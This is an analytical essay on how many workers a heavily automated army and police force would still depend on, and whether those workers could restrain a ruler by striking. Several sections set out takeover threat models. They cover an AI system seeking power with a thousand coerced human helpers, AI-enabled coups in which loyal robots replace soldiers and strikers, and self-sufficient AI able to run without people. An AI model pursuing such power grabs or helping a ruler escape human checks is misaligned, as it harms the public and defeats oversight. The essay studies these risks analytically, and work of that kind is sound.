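# How many workers an automated army and police force still needs

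## The machines, the people behind them, and how to count them

A state's coercive apparatus is the people and machines it uses to compel obedience by force or the threat of it. It includes soldiers, police officers, prison guards and border patrols, along with their weapons, vehicles and cameras. For most of history it consisted mainly of people, so a ruler who wanted to disperse a crowd had to find people willing to do it. Drones, ground robots and cameras linked to recognition software now do some of this work, and a government could in principle give them much more of it.

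Frontline enforcement means watching, arresting, guarding and fighting. Even if machines did all of it, the state would still depend on a support workforce, meaning everyone who builds, repairs, powers or resupplies the machines. Writers disagree about how large that workforce would be and whether its members could restrain a ruler by refusing to work.

An extreme case, which no state has reached, helps separate the people who enforce from the people who keep the enforcing machines running. In such a state, cameras on every main street would send video to data centres, where software would pick out faces and number plates. Drones would patrol from rooftop docks. When the software detected a forbidden gathering, armed drones and wheeled robots would go to break it up, and no officer would walk a beat anywhere in the country.

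### One drone, followed back to its suppliers

A patrol drone is fairly simple. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, lists its parts as a flight controller (the circuit board that keeps the aircraft steady), a speed controller for the motors, the motors, propellers, a camera, transmitters, receivers and a frame. Workers assemble and test the drone at a bench, but most of the labour is done earlier, in other factories and often in other countries.

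*The Drone Supply Chain War*, a December 2025 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces where the materials in drones come from. The frame is carbon fibre, spun from a polymer made mainly in Japan, the United States and China. Each small motor contains roughly 5 to 15 grams of rare-earth magnet, and China makes about 90 percent of the world's supply of these magnets, including magnets made from ore mined elsewhere. China also processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70 percent of the graphite for battery anodes. The infrared detectors that let larger drones see at night come from a handful of Western plants, which would need years to expand.

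Some of these stages are chokepoints, places in a supply chain where a few people or sites can halt everything downstream. CSIS warns that in wartime the loss of one precursor chemical or magnet alloy could stop production of an entire class of drones. RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, argues that China's dominance in magnets, older chips and sensors allows it to disrupt the wider chain. In a small example from 2024, Beijing suspended battery exports to Skydio, an American drone maker, and CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, reports that the company had to ration batteries. A strike at the same battery plants would have left Skydio just as short.

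Once in service, the drone needs electricity to charge, and the data centre that processes its video needs far more, along with cooling, network links and replacement chips. The drone therefore depends on power-station operators, line crews and chip-factory technicians. Propellers crack, batteries lose capacity and motors wear, so it also needs mechanics and clerks to order spare parts.

### Headcount, run-down time and leverage

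Three different quantities are easy to confuse when discussing these people. Headcount is the number of people a task needs, counted as full-time workers. Run-down time is how long a stock of machines stays useful once repair or resupply stops. Leverage is the power of a group of workers to extract concessions by stopping work.

A large workforce can have a long run-down time. If ten thousand camera installers walked out, the existing cameras might keep working for years, while a few dozen operators in a grid control room could shut them off in an afternoon. A short run-down time doesn't guarantee leverage either, because the ruler may have replacements ready or may force the operators back to work. Much depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that experienced workers have and nobody has fully written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher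 at the AI evaluation group METR, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly need decades to restart the factories.

The number of workers needed affects their leverage in two opposing ways. Cotra argues that it matters a great deal whether an AI system trying to seize power would need a million human helpers or a thousand, because if it needed only a thousand, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. The same reasoning applies to a human ruler, who can guard, bribe or threaten a thousand technicians more easily than a million. But each of the thousand is also harder to replace, and fewer of them have to agree to refuse before it hurts the ruler. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people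 to sustain them, and she wants someone to work out the real figure.

Reducing the number of workers to zero would take general-purpose robots, which can do many different physical tasks without being rebuilt or reprogrammed for each. It would also take closing the loop, the point at which robots do all the work of making and maintaining robots and everything robots need. In January 2026 Cotra proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and infrastructure that could keep running and growing if every human died. She writes that just to stay powered on, such systems would have to continually repair and eventually replace their own power supply, chips and buildings. She also notes that AI systems could plausibly hold firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks for them, so relying on workers does not necessarily give those workers power over the systems.

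### The headcount formula

A fleet of fixed size creates two streams of work. Mechanics repair the machines in service, and factories replace the ones that wear out. The yearly hours are therefore:

yearly hours = (stock × repair hours per machine per year) + (stock ÷ service life in years) × embodied labour

Embodied labour is all the working hours that go into making one unit, including its parts and materials. Dividing those hours by about 1,800, the hours one person works in a year, gives a headcount.

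As an invented example, suppose a state keeps 100,000 machines, each of which takes 200 hours of labor to build, lasts four years and needs 50 hours of repair a year. Repairs take 100,000 × 50 = 5 million hours a year. Replacing the 25,000 machines that wear out each year takes another 25,000 × 200 = 5 million. If each worker works 1,800 hours a year, the total of 10 million hours requires about 5,600 workers. Building the original fleet would take 20 million hours, or about 11,000 people working for a year.

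Changing one invented figure at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Case (all figures invented) | Repair hours a year | Replacement hours a year | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year life, 50 repair hours | 5 million | 5 million | about 5,600 |
| Repair hours cut to 25 | 2.5 million | 5 million | about 4,200 |
| Life cut to one year | 5 million | 20 million | about 13,900 |
| Life cut to one month | 5 million | 240 million | about 136,000 |

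When drones don't last long, the number of workers needed depends heavily on their service life. An army that loses its drones within weeks could need more than twenty times as many workers as a police force that keeps an identical fleet until it wears out. The assumed 200 hours of labor to build each drone matters just as much in that situation, and it needs to be checked against evidence from factories.

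The US Army has its own official version of the repair half of the formula. As RAND, an American research organisation, described in 2007, the Army calculates how many mechanics it needs by multiplying the yearly maintenance hours per item by the number of items, then dividing by the hours a soldier has available for the job in a year. Those available hours are hard to establish. The Army starts with a 24-hour day and subtracts time for sleep, guarding the unit, moving it and other duties. At the time of RAND's report, it had studied these deductions only twice, in 1983 and 1992, and had collected no new field data for the second study.

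Civilian working hours also vary between countries. The 1,800-hour figure is close to the 2024 averages for the United States (1,796) and South Korea (1,865) in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a Japanese labour institute's table of OECD data. The same fleet would need about 4,600 workers at Mexico's 2,193 hours and about 7,500 at Germany's 1,331. The comparison is rough because the averages include part-time workers, and JILPT warns against using them to compare levels between countries. Still, the choice of annual hours changes the number of workers much less than a plausible error in service life would.

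### How long the fleet lasts without them

The simplest model of what happens if all those workers stop treats machine failures as random, so an old machine is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. The share of machines still working after *t* years is then e^(−t/m), where *m* is the mean life. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the median life as 0.693 times the mean. With a mean life of four years, half of the machines have failed after about 2.8 years. About 78,000 of the 100,000 machines still work after one year, and about 37,000 after four.

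Half is an arbitrary threshold. A ruler who needs only a quarter of the fleet has about 5.5 years, and one who needs 90% of it has about five months.

NIST cautions that the model suits the long middle stretch of a product's life, when early defects and wear are not a concern. If every machine instead wore out at exactly four years and the fleet held an even mix of ages, half would be gone after two years and all of them after four. If the government had bought the whole fleet new on the same day, all the machines would wear out at once, four years later.

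A larger difficulty is that a four-year life normally assumes the machines are being repaired. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 50 repair hours a year consist of five ten-hour jobs, each fixing a fault that would otherwise ground the machine. Without mechanics, each of these faults becomes permanent, so the failure rate rises from 0.25 to 5.25 a year and half of the fleet is out of action in about seven weeks. A real fleet would take between seven weeks and 2.8 years to lose half its machines, since some faults are minor and soldiers can strip broken machines for parts. The time depends on how much of the maintenance is urgent, which cannot be worked out from the headcount.

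Inputs also differ in how long the apparatus can run after their supply stops. A data centre without electricity stops when its backup power runs out, but its chips may keep working for years after the last delivery of new ones. The apparatus as a whole can run only until the first essential input runs out.

### Posts that someone must always fill

Some work does not grow with the number of machines. A grid control room and a drone fleet's control room each need somebody on duty at all hours, whether there are ten drones or ten thousand. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,800 of them, so keeping one post always staffed takes 4.9 workers, or about five people.

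Prisons have thousands of posts that must be staffed around the clock, and they have measured carefully how many employees each one needs. ASCA (2014), an association of American prison administrators, calculated that Nevada needed 5.10 full-time staff per post, whether shifts lasted eight or twelve hours. Virginia's figure was 5.13 in 1997 and had risen to 6.30 by 2024, according to *Security Staff Assessment and Relief Factor Recalculation* (2024), a study for the state by the consultancy CGL Companies. CGL attributed the increase to long training combined with a high number of new hires, since recruits are on the payroll while they train but can't yet cover a post. At 6.30, each employee covers a post for only about 1,400 hours a year.

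Virginia's prisons also show that an institution can keep running with fewer workers than its calculated requirement. In 2023 almost 27 percent of security positions were vacant, but the prisons stayed open. Exhausted staff worked extra hours, captains did the work of ordinary officers, and some housing units had no supervision. CGL Companies called the staffing dangerously low in many places. A strike that removed a quarter of a control-room workforce might likewise cause overtime and accidents well before it caused a shutdown.

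For the invented fleet, staffing 200 desks around the clock would add about 1,000 people to the 5,600. Some would be frontline staff, such as operators who watch the drones' video, and others would be part of the support workforce, such as technicians on duty in a data centre.

### Where to stop counting

The 200 hours of embodied labour in the example depend on how far back the count goes. If 40 of those hours are final assembly, counting only those gives about 3,300 workers for the whole fleet, not 5,600. Going further back adds the workers who made the motor, the wire in the motor, the copper in the wire, and even the boots worn at the copper smelter.

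Environmental researchers have met the same problem when adding up the pollution behind a product. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, note that such a count always leaves something out because it depends on a chosen boundary. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, found that the omission can be on the order of 50 percent. Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004), in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches*, observe that analysts typically choose the boundary without a scientific basis. These studies concern resources and emissions, so the 50 percent figure does not carry over to labour, but working hours accumulate along a supply chain in the same way.

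A simplified example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose each hour of work at one stage requires half an hour at the stage that supplies it. An hour of assembly then requires half an hour of parts-making, a quarter of an hour of materials work and so on, for a total of two hours. Counting only assembly captures half of this labour, and including the parts factories raises the share to three-quarters. Lenzen's remedy is to supplement the direct count with input-output analysis, which uses national statistics on what each industry buys from the others to estimate the whole series. This method is less precise because the statistics cover broad industries and treat a drone motor much like any other electrical product.

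Armed forces argue about a similar line when they calculate the tooth-to-tail ratio, which compares fighters with support staff. Nussbaum (2015), in *Changing the Tooth-to-Tail Ratio Using Robotics and Automation to Beat Sequestration*, counted about 287,000 active-duty US Air Force personnel supporting 20,300 war fighters, or 14 to 1, and noted that where the line falls is much debated. She also gave ratios of 45 to 1 with reserves and 60 to 1 with civilian employees, but the headcounts in her article yield only about 16 to 1 and 21 to 1. None of these figures include contractors, who do much of the support work, or the people who build the aircraft.

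Workers who only partly serve the coercive apparatus are also hard to count. Suppose a power station employs 500 people and sells 2 percent of its output to the data centre behind the cameras. Counting by hours assigns ten of them to the coercive apparatus, but ten people cannot run the station, and a government that wants to power the data centre needs most of the 500 at work. Lee argues that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do whatever the robots cannot, even if that is 1 percent of the job, and that the same holds at every other mine, forest and telephone pole in the chain. Clara Collier, who moderated his conversation with Cotra, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. Lee said he did not know whether the total was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions of people.

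## The view that the workforce stays large and keeps its power

The argument that a ruler with an army of machines would still depend on ordinary people combines an old theory of political power, a history of coal and oil, and Timothy B. Lee's doubts about robots. No single writer makes it in full. The theory and the history deal with what workers can gain by refusing to work, while Lee's doubts bear on whether workers will still be needed.

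### Borrowed eyes and arms

Around 1550 the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (1942 translation) why a million people would obey one man. He points out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that his subjects lend him all the others he uses to spy on them and beat them. La Boétie argues that if they stop supporting the tyrant, he will collapse like a statue that has lost its pedestal, without their having to attack him.

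Someone who holds this view would argue that a ruler who relies on cameras and drones for surveillance and force still depends on workers, now the ones who make the cameras and charge the drones.

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent resistance, developed the older idea into a theory. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, traces a government's power to six sources: its authority, the number of people who help it, their skills, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions (the punishments it can inflict). All six depend on the cooperation of subjects, who can therefore restrict them. In his view, more extensive and detailed control takes more help, which would make a state that watches every street more dependent than one that only collects taxes. He also thinks that losing technicians, officials and advisers weakens a ruler out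 of proportion to their number, and that they can do harm by working badly as well as by walking out. Even the means of punishment depend on cooperation, since strikes in munitions factories and on the transport system can leave the police and army short of weapons.

Machines do remove one of the ways Sharp expects violence against peaceful protesters to rebound on a regime. He argues that such violence troubles the soldiers and police who carry it out, and some then refuse orders. A drone feels nothing, and the mechanic who changes its battery may live far from the protest. Refusal by mechanics also works more slowly. When riot police mutiny, the repression they were carrying out stops that day, but a mechanics' strike takes effect only as machines fail. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 machines would take between seven weeks and 2.8 years to lose half its number.

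Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic, argued in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989) that Sharp's theory is too simple about workers. They can all walk off the job in principle, but in practice status, skill, pay, gender and ethnicity divide them, the regime may have bought some of them with favours, and an employer can usually hire others. Many also benefit from the system they might bring down. Martin also criticised Sharp for neglecting technology, because the technology a society depends on partly determines who can usefully withdraw support.

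### Why coal miners had power and oil workers had less

Timothy Mitchell, a scholar of the Middle East at Columbia University, focuses on technology. In *Carbon democracy* (2009), an article he later expanded into a book, he argues that coal gave workers a new kind of political power. Industrial countries drew much of their energy from a few coalfields and moved it along a few railways, canals and docks. Large numbers of workers had to gather at the junctions, where they could slow or stop the supply to every factory, home and steam engine downstream. Nobody had been in that position with firewood, wind and water power, which were spread thinly over the countryside.

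Between 1881 and 1905 American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. Mitchell puts their militancy down partly to the layout of the mine, where pairs of men worked their own section of the seam out of a manager's sight and fought to stay independent. But he credits the success of their strikes to the coal that connected the mine with everyone who burned it. In a passage of the book reproduced in the blog post *Democracy and fossil fuels* (2017), he writes that workers already had demands but had lacked an effective way to make powerful people listen. In the strikes between 1919 and 1926 he sees the growth of a "triple alliance" of miners, dockers and railwaymen that could shut down coal's whole route. Fear of such stoppages, in his account, helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting welfare programmes and votes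 for all. The effect of the strikes is hard to separate from that of growing cities and new political parties, which Mitchell also discusses, and he denies that a fuel by itself determines a country's politics.

Oil weakened the workers' position. Underground pressure brings it to the surface, so producing it takes fewer workers than producing the same energy from coal, and those workers stay above ground where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumping stations replaced railways, and ships that burn oil need no stokers. In Tripoli, on the Lebanese coast, where two million tons of oil arrived each year, a government official complained that a single cotton mill employed four times as many people as the oil terminal and refinery together. Countries exported 60 to 80 percent of their oil but about 15 percent of their coal, and if a strike halted one oilfield, companies could send their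 tankers to load at another. According to Mitchell, American planners put steel and Marshall Plan money into Middle Eastern oil partly to undermine Europe's coal miners.

He compares coal's routes to a tree, with branches at each end and one trunk, and oil's to an electricity grid, which offers more than one path. Suppose a product passes through ten stages, each with one supplier, and each supplier's workers have a 10 percent chance of being on strike in a given month. If the strikes are unrelated, the chance that at least one stage stops is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If every stage instead has three suppliers, any of which could meet the whole demand alone, a stage stops only when all three strike at once. The chance of that is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand, and the chance that the product stops falls to about 1 percent. The workforce may be larger than before, but it has lost almost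 all its power to stop production by striking.

By this test, a drone's supply chain is part tree and part grid. Many workshops can assemble a drone, but the magnets in its motors come overwhelmingly from China, and a government that can't get them elsewhere is like a city that gets all its coal from one field. Repair can also be a bottleneck. Mitchell cites the historian Hanna Batatu on the railway workshops at Schalchiyyah in Iraq, where the Communist Party concentrated its organisers in the 1940s because the main stores and all the repair work were there. Batatu judged that a stoppage of ten to fifteen days would have halted every train in the country. A police force that sent all its drones to one depot for repair would have the same weakness, but could remove it by building a second depot.

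### Lee's reasons for expecting people to remain

The miners had leverage because nobody could get coal out without them. Whether any workers will have that leverage in future depends on progress in robotics, which Lee, in his 2026 debate with Ajeya Cotra, expects to be slow. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never arrives. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

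Lee calls his view a strong intuition, based on his reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability engineering, maintenance labour and thin margins held them back. By his account, Waymo's driverless cars handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

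Humanoid robots face a harder version of the same problem. Lee describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth buying, however good its software is. For most tasks, a simpler machine can already do 90 percent of the work if someone sets the box of parts beside it. So he expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire a person for the rest, and expand production.

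Whether the workforce stays large depends heavily on that expansion. Automating 95 percent of the hours behind the invented fleet would cut its 5,600 workers to 280, and automating 99 percent would cut them to 56. Employment would hold steady only if the state bought 20 or 100 times as many machines, respectively. Lee's better reason for expecting a large number is that the remaining tasks are scattered, so the workers must be too. As with a control room, keeping one person on hand at all hours at each of 1,000 sites takes about 4,900 workers, however little each of them has to do. Travelling crews would reduce that figure wherever a fault can wait a day or two.

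Lee also expects experienced workers to be hard to copy. He guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks but still need people to fix machines when they break and to know the right settings for each one, though he admits that he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. He concedes that an AI system could in theory run a whole society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do everything cost-effectively. This weakens his point, because if the system held the expertise, workers would supply only manual labor, and a ruler could replace a striker with anyone able to follow instructions.

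### What "tens of millions" refers to

Lee thought that a heavily automated future society would need tens of millions of people, far more than the thousand Cotra had suggested. He also answered "Yeah" to Cotra's guess that AI systems in the present economy need tens of millions. If both figures were right, automation would barely reduce the number of people needed, unless the future AI population were much larger. Neither guess rests on a count. Cotra wants a count that separates the steps people do from those machines do, so that she can track how the number shrinks.

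Even a good count would not establish how many workers a ruler needs, because Cotra and Lee were discussing self-sufficient AI, not repression. A government that wants to police its own population doesn't have to multiply its AI systems, and it can import chips or run old ones for years. It also has a living population to draw on. Lee's example is an industry whose entire staff vanishes, whereas a strike leaves supervisors, pensioners and people who don't want to join. Mitchell notes that the British kept trains running during a 1936 strike in Palestine by bringing in Royal Navy engineers. A repressive government might depend directly on thousands of people, not millions. But unlike AI systems in a world without humans, it needs its population to have food and heat. Lee's argument leaves out the leverage this gives farmers, lorry drivers and power workers over a ruler.

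### Whether a large workforce could act together

Friedrich Engels's 1873 argument dismissing the general strike applies well to the workforce of an automated army and police force. He wrote that workers lacked the resources and organisation to stop a whole country, and that if they ever acquired them, they could overthrow the state without a strike. Rosa Luxemburg disagreed after watching strikes paralyse Russia in 1905. She saw separate economic disputes combine into a single force without a unified movement directing them. Mitchell, who recounts both arguments, adds that her account missed the role of railways and canals in bringing these workers together.

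Lee's scattered workers have no such meeting place. Each mine and each run of cable needs its own person on the spot, which makes the workers hard to automate but also keeps them apart. They work for different employers, often in different countries, and a copper miner may not know that his copper ends up in a police drone. If he stops work over it, he also cuts off hospitals and his own neighbours. Sharp treats independent organisations as essential to any successful refusal. He writes that united rulers can deal with their subjects one at a time if the subjects have no organisations of their own.

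Skilled technicians are easier to organise, because there are fewer of them and many work side by side. They may also have the most to lose. La Boétie thought that a tyrant's guards protected him less than a chain of dependants did: half a dozen favourites, six hundred people who profit under them, six thousand under those, and eventually millions who gain something from his rule. A government could place its chip engineers and grid operators high in that chain.

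In the ten-stage example, the chance of a stoppage would go back up from 1 percent to 65 percent if the workers at all three suppliers of each stage always struck together. They would need a union, or something like one, that reached across competing firms and often across borders, and that could feed its members for as long as the machines kept running. Mitchell recounts that oil workers who shut down an Iraqi pumping station in 1948 held out for a fortnight. The company then surrounded the station with armoured cars and machine guns and stopped food from reaching them.

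## The view that robots will replace the workforce

Strikes work only if the ruler can't replace the strikers, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think advanced AI could make replacing them easy. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published their report *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. They point out that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. A leader whose AI workers were loyal to him alone would no longer need those people. After a coup, they write, the new rulers might make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective by replacing workers with AI systems, and could eventually replace their own allies too.

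### What the coup argument takes for granted

The authors mean AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace every soldier and manual labourer. They stress that current systems fall far short of this, though many researchers think it plausible within five or ten years. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, including its purchase price, and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced.

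These premises imply most of the conclusion, because a robot that can do every manual job can replace a striking worker. It is less clear how a ruler would get such robots and keep them working. The main text doesn't cover who would make the magnets, mend the power lines or supply the spare parts. In one of the paper's scenarios, the head of an AI company orders his robots to build an army of tiny drones, and thousands of them patrol the capital. By then the company has replaced all its employees and owns a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots, so the scenario begins after the company has solved the supply problem.

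This omission matters more for keeping power than for seizing it. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening. Without mechanics, the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 drones would take at least seven weeks to lose half its machines, and a coup could be over by then. A strike is a greater threat to the new ruler in the months that follow, when the regime needs batteries, parts and electricity.

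The machines would also have to be loyal. The authors expect pressure on governments to make military AI follow the law, and they recommend training AI systems to refuse to take part in coups. Machines trained this way could refuse an order much as soldiers can. But a head of state might insist on systems that obey him first, and the authors fear that a war scare would lead armies to deploy robots without careful checks.

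### Three stages of automation

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar try to work out how fast robots could take over physical work. They divide the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. Each worker wears a camera and microphone and gets advice from software in real time. The software also reorganises whole factories. The authors estimate that more productive workers would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. They multiply these gains and round the result to about ten times today's output. More people would do manual work in this stage than do now.

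In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. No single robot copies itself. A whole set of factories does so together, each making parts for machines that make other machines. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed in two ways:

- In 2022 American manufacturers produced value worth about half of the physical capital they used. If all of it had been new capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years. They think better direction by AI could shorten that by a factor of two to four.
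- A $100,000 humanoid that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. New factories cost more and take a year or two to build, which stretches the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers bring it back to about one.

The main text gives a doubling time of about a year, although an appendix settles on "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years. The authors also concede that other equipment, such as factories or infrastructure, might get cheaper more slowly than robots and slow overall growth.

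The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things. Small organisms reproduce quickly (fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks), so the authors suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Flies show that something with a brain can reproduce this fast, but that is far from showing that engineers can build robots that do. A ruler wouldn't need this stage to replace his mechanics.

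### Binder's calculation

An estimate based on manufacturing alone leaves out the mines and power stations that supply it. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, includes them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, which industry can manufacture like any other equipment. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

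In an invented example, an economy has two industries, one making metal and the other making machines, and both use the same kind of machine. A machine can produce 20 tons of metal a year or build two new machines a year, each containing 10 tons of metal. If the economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest with 50 in each industry. The 50 in the metal industry produce 1,000 tons a year, exactly enough for the other 50 to build 100 machines. If ten old machines wear out, the economy ends the year with 190, and at that rate it doubles in about 13 months.

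If each new machine contained 20 tons of metal, two-thirds of the machines would have to make metal, and the number of machines would take about a year and a half to double. An industry that needs a lot of equipment slows every industry that buys from it.

If each machine needed a human operator and there were only 100 operators, the 90 extra machines would stand idle, so their owners would build only enough to replace the ones that wore out. Binder thinks the present economy is in roughly this position, since it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of its investment on replacement. He finds that with robot workers, output could double about once a year.

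He estimates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The economy takes much longer to double because robots are a small part of it, and factories, machine tools and power stations take longer to reproduce. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a technical post from 2026, gives growth rates under different assumptions. The table combines them with figures from the essay.

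| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Factories run their present hours | about 15 months |
| Factories run almost round the clock | about 11 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, present hours | just over two years |
| People consume half of output | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | closer to two years than one |

Binder writes in the essay that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. In the technical post, the same rise adds most of a year to the doubling time, though doubling in two years would still be extraordinarily fast.

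All of this assumes AI that can do any remote job a person can, at a competitive cost. Binder says that current systems are not close to this and that his attempts to automate his job have failed. He argues that once such AI exists, robots will follow, because people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s and the machines lacked only a cheap, competent operator. Lee's worry about robots that keep breaking down applies here too, because a robot that wears out within six weeks never pays for itself. Most economists predict far slower growth. Binder replies that this amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and he allows that they may be right.

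He also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. He considers this cautious, since people designed those methods around human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a later post in the series, lists things a mine without people would not need, such as lunches, management offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems.

The frozen tables can also hide bottlenecks within broad industries. One reader of the first post suggested that advanced chip production would hold growth back because it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital required and that building more capacity could compensate for long lead times. He conceded that he hadn't investigated in detail and might be missing a bottleneck inside a broader industry. A bottleneck in rare-earth magnets could be missed in the same way.

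### The slower start

The present economy also has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. Suppose that 80 of the 100 machines can only make sofas. If the other 20 grow by 90 percent a year, they will take almost three years to reach 120 and double the total, even if no sofa machine wears out.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* applies this reasoning to 71 groups of American industries while holding living standards steady. Machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity is slowest because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment. In the model, electricity and other utilities take 2.4 years to double if all equipment runs around the clock and new plants open without delay, and 4.3 years at present operating hours. With construction delays and realistic saving, the doubling time is usually four to five years. Binder's essay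 estimates about four years, with another doubling two years later.

In a simpler version of the model, investors put 13 percent of national income into a separate robot economy, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, output still doubles in about twelve years, because the robot economy's growth compounds. A ruler might therefore build up a robot workforce without involving most of the country, if outside suppliers kept selling to the robot economy in the early years.

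Human workers could do well in those early years. Binder expects investors to bid for machinery and construction crews, and he thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories while the boom lasted. Forethought's first stage also needs large numbers of manual workers. The people building power stations and robot factories could then delay the project meant to replace them, so a ruler who wanted to automate quickly would have reason to pay them well or to stop them from leaving.

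### The last task in twenty

Binder's build-out assumes that robots can do everything, but he also answers critics who doubt that every job can be automated. If people must still do one task in twenty, he argues, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because the people freed from the other nineteen tasks can do the remaining one. He thinks engineers would probably have automated that task too by the time the economy had grown that much.

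This works only if the freed workers can learn the remaining task. If that task is fixing chip-making machines, a former shop assistant may need years of training, and growth will stall much sooner. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), a draft they call very preliminary, that such "weak links" would limit a growth explosion.

Binder's answer also concerns output and does not address the workers' leverage. However large the economy had grown, production would still stop if the people doing the remaining task stopped working, and each of them would halt twenty times as much work as before. Binder's case for replacing the workforce therefore depends on automating the last tasks too, which he expects to happen but does not support with a calculation.

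He also writes that a few years of delay in putting the technology to use is a rounding error, since nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for a forecast of the world economy, but those years would matter a great deal to a union deciding whether to strike next spring.

### Cotra's milestone

AI systems would be doing all of this work once they reached Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI, meaning they could keep running and growing without people. She thinks they might reach it within five years and more likely than not will within ten. On that forecast, AI systems would probably survive a plague that killed everyone in early 2036.

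Her definition requires robots to be in place as well as capable. If people still maintained the power stations because nobody had given machines the job, the AI systems might not be able to build and install the robots they needed before the power failed. A ruler whose power stations still relied on people would also depend on those workers. Even if he had ordered capable robots, he could lose to a strike that shut down the grid before they were installed.

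Cotra expects a gap of a couple of years at most between robots becoming capable of the AI industry's work and doing it, because the industry faces little regulation and is open to new technology, and AI companies could take over suppliers that were slow to automate. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where automation may be less profitable. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would take over many physical jobs at once, just as language models learned to code, write essays and converse at around the same time.

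She has two answers to Lee's point about tacit knowledge. Companies would train AI systems on specialists' jobs because it would be profitable, and a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest from textbooks and trial and error, though it would do the work badly at first. The second answer is weaker during a power cut, when a ruler can't wait for the system to learn.

Cotra also expects a period when robots do most of the work, people fill the remaining gaps, and nobody can tell whether self-sufficiency has been reached. A strike during that period would be risky for both sides, because neither the ruler nor the strikers would know how long he could manage without them.

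A ruler could probably get enough robots to replace the workforce. The invented fleet needs 10 million hours of work a year, and a robot that worked every hour of the year at human speed would supply 8,760 hours. Replacing all 5,600 workers would take about 1,150 such robots, or a few thousand if they had to be spread across many mines and factories. Forethought estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total, which suggests that factories can already make enough. Replacing the workforce depends on whether the robots can do the jobs, and do them without human mechanics.

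### Rulers who need nobody

Binder draws a political conclusion from his figures: "Full automation could make every state a petrostate." Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, he writes, and that need has made rulers answer to them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people. He compares people who neither pay taxes nor serve as soldiers to the horses that engines made surplus.

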